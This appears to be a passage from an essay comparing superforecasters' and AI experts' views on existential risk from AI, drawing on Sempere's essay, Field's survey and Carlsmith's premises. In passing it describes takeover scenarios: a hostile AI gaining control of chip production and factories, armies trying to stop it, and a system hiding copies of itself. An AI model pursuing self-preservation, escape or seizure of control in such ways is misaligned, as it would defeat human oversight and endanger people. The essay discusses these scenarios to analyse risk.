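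One of the eleven, Sempere, also wrote a well-known skeptical essay. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) explains why he is uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. Sempere helped to found Samotsvety and contributed to its forecasts, so he had very likely encountered the argument.

He worries partly about which arguments people find and pass on. Suppose there are twenty good arguments that AI is dangerous and twenty that it isn't, none of them yet discovered. If fifty people are paid to look for the first kind and five look for the second in their spare time, a newcomer may hear fifteen arguments for danger and four against. She could understand all nineteen perfectly and still be misled about the balance. Careful reading wouldn't fix this, because nobody has written down the missing arguments yet.

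Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts, and thinks the community worried about AI has problems with how it forms beliefs. He admits that he may be rationalising his unease by putting it into words. His objection is a more careful version of what some XPT forecasters wrote about hype, and it shows that a forecaster without special standing in AI can make a serious conceptual criticism.

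Sempere's essay gives the skeptics only limited support. He still thinks existential risk from AI is important, and he is arguing against near-certainty. Someone could accept everything he says about selection and imperfect concepts and still put the risk at 10%, far above what most superforecasters gave.

### How much AI experts know about the argument

Many AI researchers haven't studied the argument for AI risk, though people worried about AI often contrast superforecasters with experts as if the experts had. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, most of them academics. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, as had 70% of the academics. A third of all respondents were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem.

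Field's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and they may not be typical. Some respondents may also have had the idea without knowing the term. About half agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

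Field found that the people least familiar with these concepts were the least worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement.

This is some of the best evidence for the charge of misunderstanding, although it concerns AI researchers, not superforecasters, and the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who worry about AI go and read about it. In addition, about 9% of Field's sample were AI safety researchers, most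 of them from a fellowship in which Field took part, and that group alone could produce much of the correlation.

Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading warnings makes people more worried. He randomly assigned people to read one of four short pieces: three warnings about AI or technology and an ordinary news article. Those who read the warnings didn't clearly become more worried than those who read the news. Five minutes of reading can't replace a proper education in the subject, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the 2023 collaboration, in which skeptics spent about 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their forecasts.

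The safety researchers had gaps too, as they were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning ideas than the other respondents. An XPT participant made roughly this complaint about the concerned side. So the generalists aren't disagreeing with experts who have mastered everything relevant.

### Judging outside one's field

Nearly everyone who gives a probability that AI will cause human extinction is judging something outside their field. A machine-learning researcher knows how developers train models but has no special insight into whether two rival governments would agree to shut one down. A superforecaster may have that insight without knowing how training works.

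People who judge questions outside their field can lack evidence, skill or both. Evidence is easier to acquire, and the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration acquired a lot of it by reading and asking experts questions. Skill usually takes practice and correction. A historian can read a hundred medical papers and still miss an unsuitable control group, a problem that doctors and statisticians spend years learning to spot.

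An outsider can still reasonably disagree with insiders. Most people who have studied astrology for decades believe in it, but outsiders can ignore them without learning to draw a horoscope, because astrologers' predictions don't come true and people who doubted astrology mostly never took it up. AI risk has a similar selection effect to some extent, since many of the people who know the arguments best studied them because they were worried. But it is too early for the prediction of extinction to have failed.

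Outsiders can also be right for poor reasons. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, argued in 1912 that the continents move. Many geologists rejected this. They were right that the forces he proposed were far too weak, but the continents do move. Superforecasters could likewise have good objections to parts of an AI-risk argument whose conclusion is true.

Some questions about AI risk are conceptual, such as whether most goals would give a capable system a reason to seek power. Nobody has a scored record on questions like this, so a good forecasting record adds little, and people have to read the arguments. The superforecasters' objections on these questions were mixed. Several objected that AI wouldn't be malicious, though the argument for AI risk doesn't require malice. But Kim's suggestion that no AI would have both the motive and the ability to exterminate people is a real conceptual challenge.

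Other parts are technical, such as whether training produces unintended goals or how soon AI will be able to run a laboratory. Specialist knowledge should help with these, and there is a little evidence that it does. In the XPT, AI's progress on tests surprised the experts less than it surprised the superforecasters.

Specialists may also forecast better than generalists over long periods on some subjects. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, though not on another topic in the study. This is unusually good evidence because the forecasts are old enough to check.

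The remaining parts are about how institutions would act, such as whether a company would withdraw a profitable system that had started to misbehave, or whether armies would stop one that was seizing factories. Superforecasters' experience is most relevant here. One XPT team listed six military powers that might try to stop a hostile AI while it was still gaining control of chip production and mining. Another argued that armed forces adopt new technology without understanding it, and that this makes an AI-assisted nuclear war more likely. A person can weigh these arguments without knowing machine learning, and a good knowledge of military history would help.

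Replacing only Carlsmith's estimates for his first three premises, which are mostly about technology and the incentives to use it, with the superforecasters' 2023 medians from Good Judgment's review of his report would raise his overall estimate from 5% to about 10%. Replacing only his estimates for the fourth and fifth premises, that the systems do great damage and then disempower humanity, would lower it to about 0.25%. The superforecasters' skepticism is therefore concentrated in two premises that depend heavily on how people respond, and their record gives the most reason to trust them on roughly this kind of question.

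But these two premises are also partly technical. Whether people would stop an AI depends on how well they respond and on how capable it is, so a forecaster who gives a single number has judged both. A superforecaster might correctly predict that governments would react strongly once an AI system had done a trillion dollars of damage, but that reaction wouldn't be enough if the system had already hidden copies of itself in thousands of places. Whether it could do that is a question for computer scientists.
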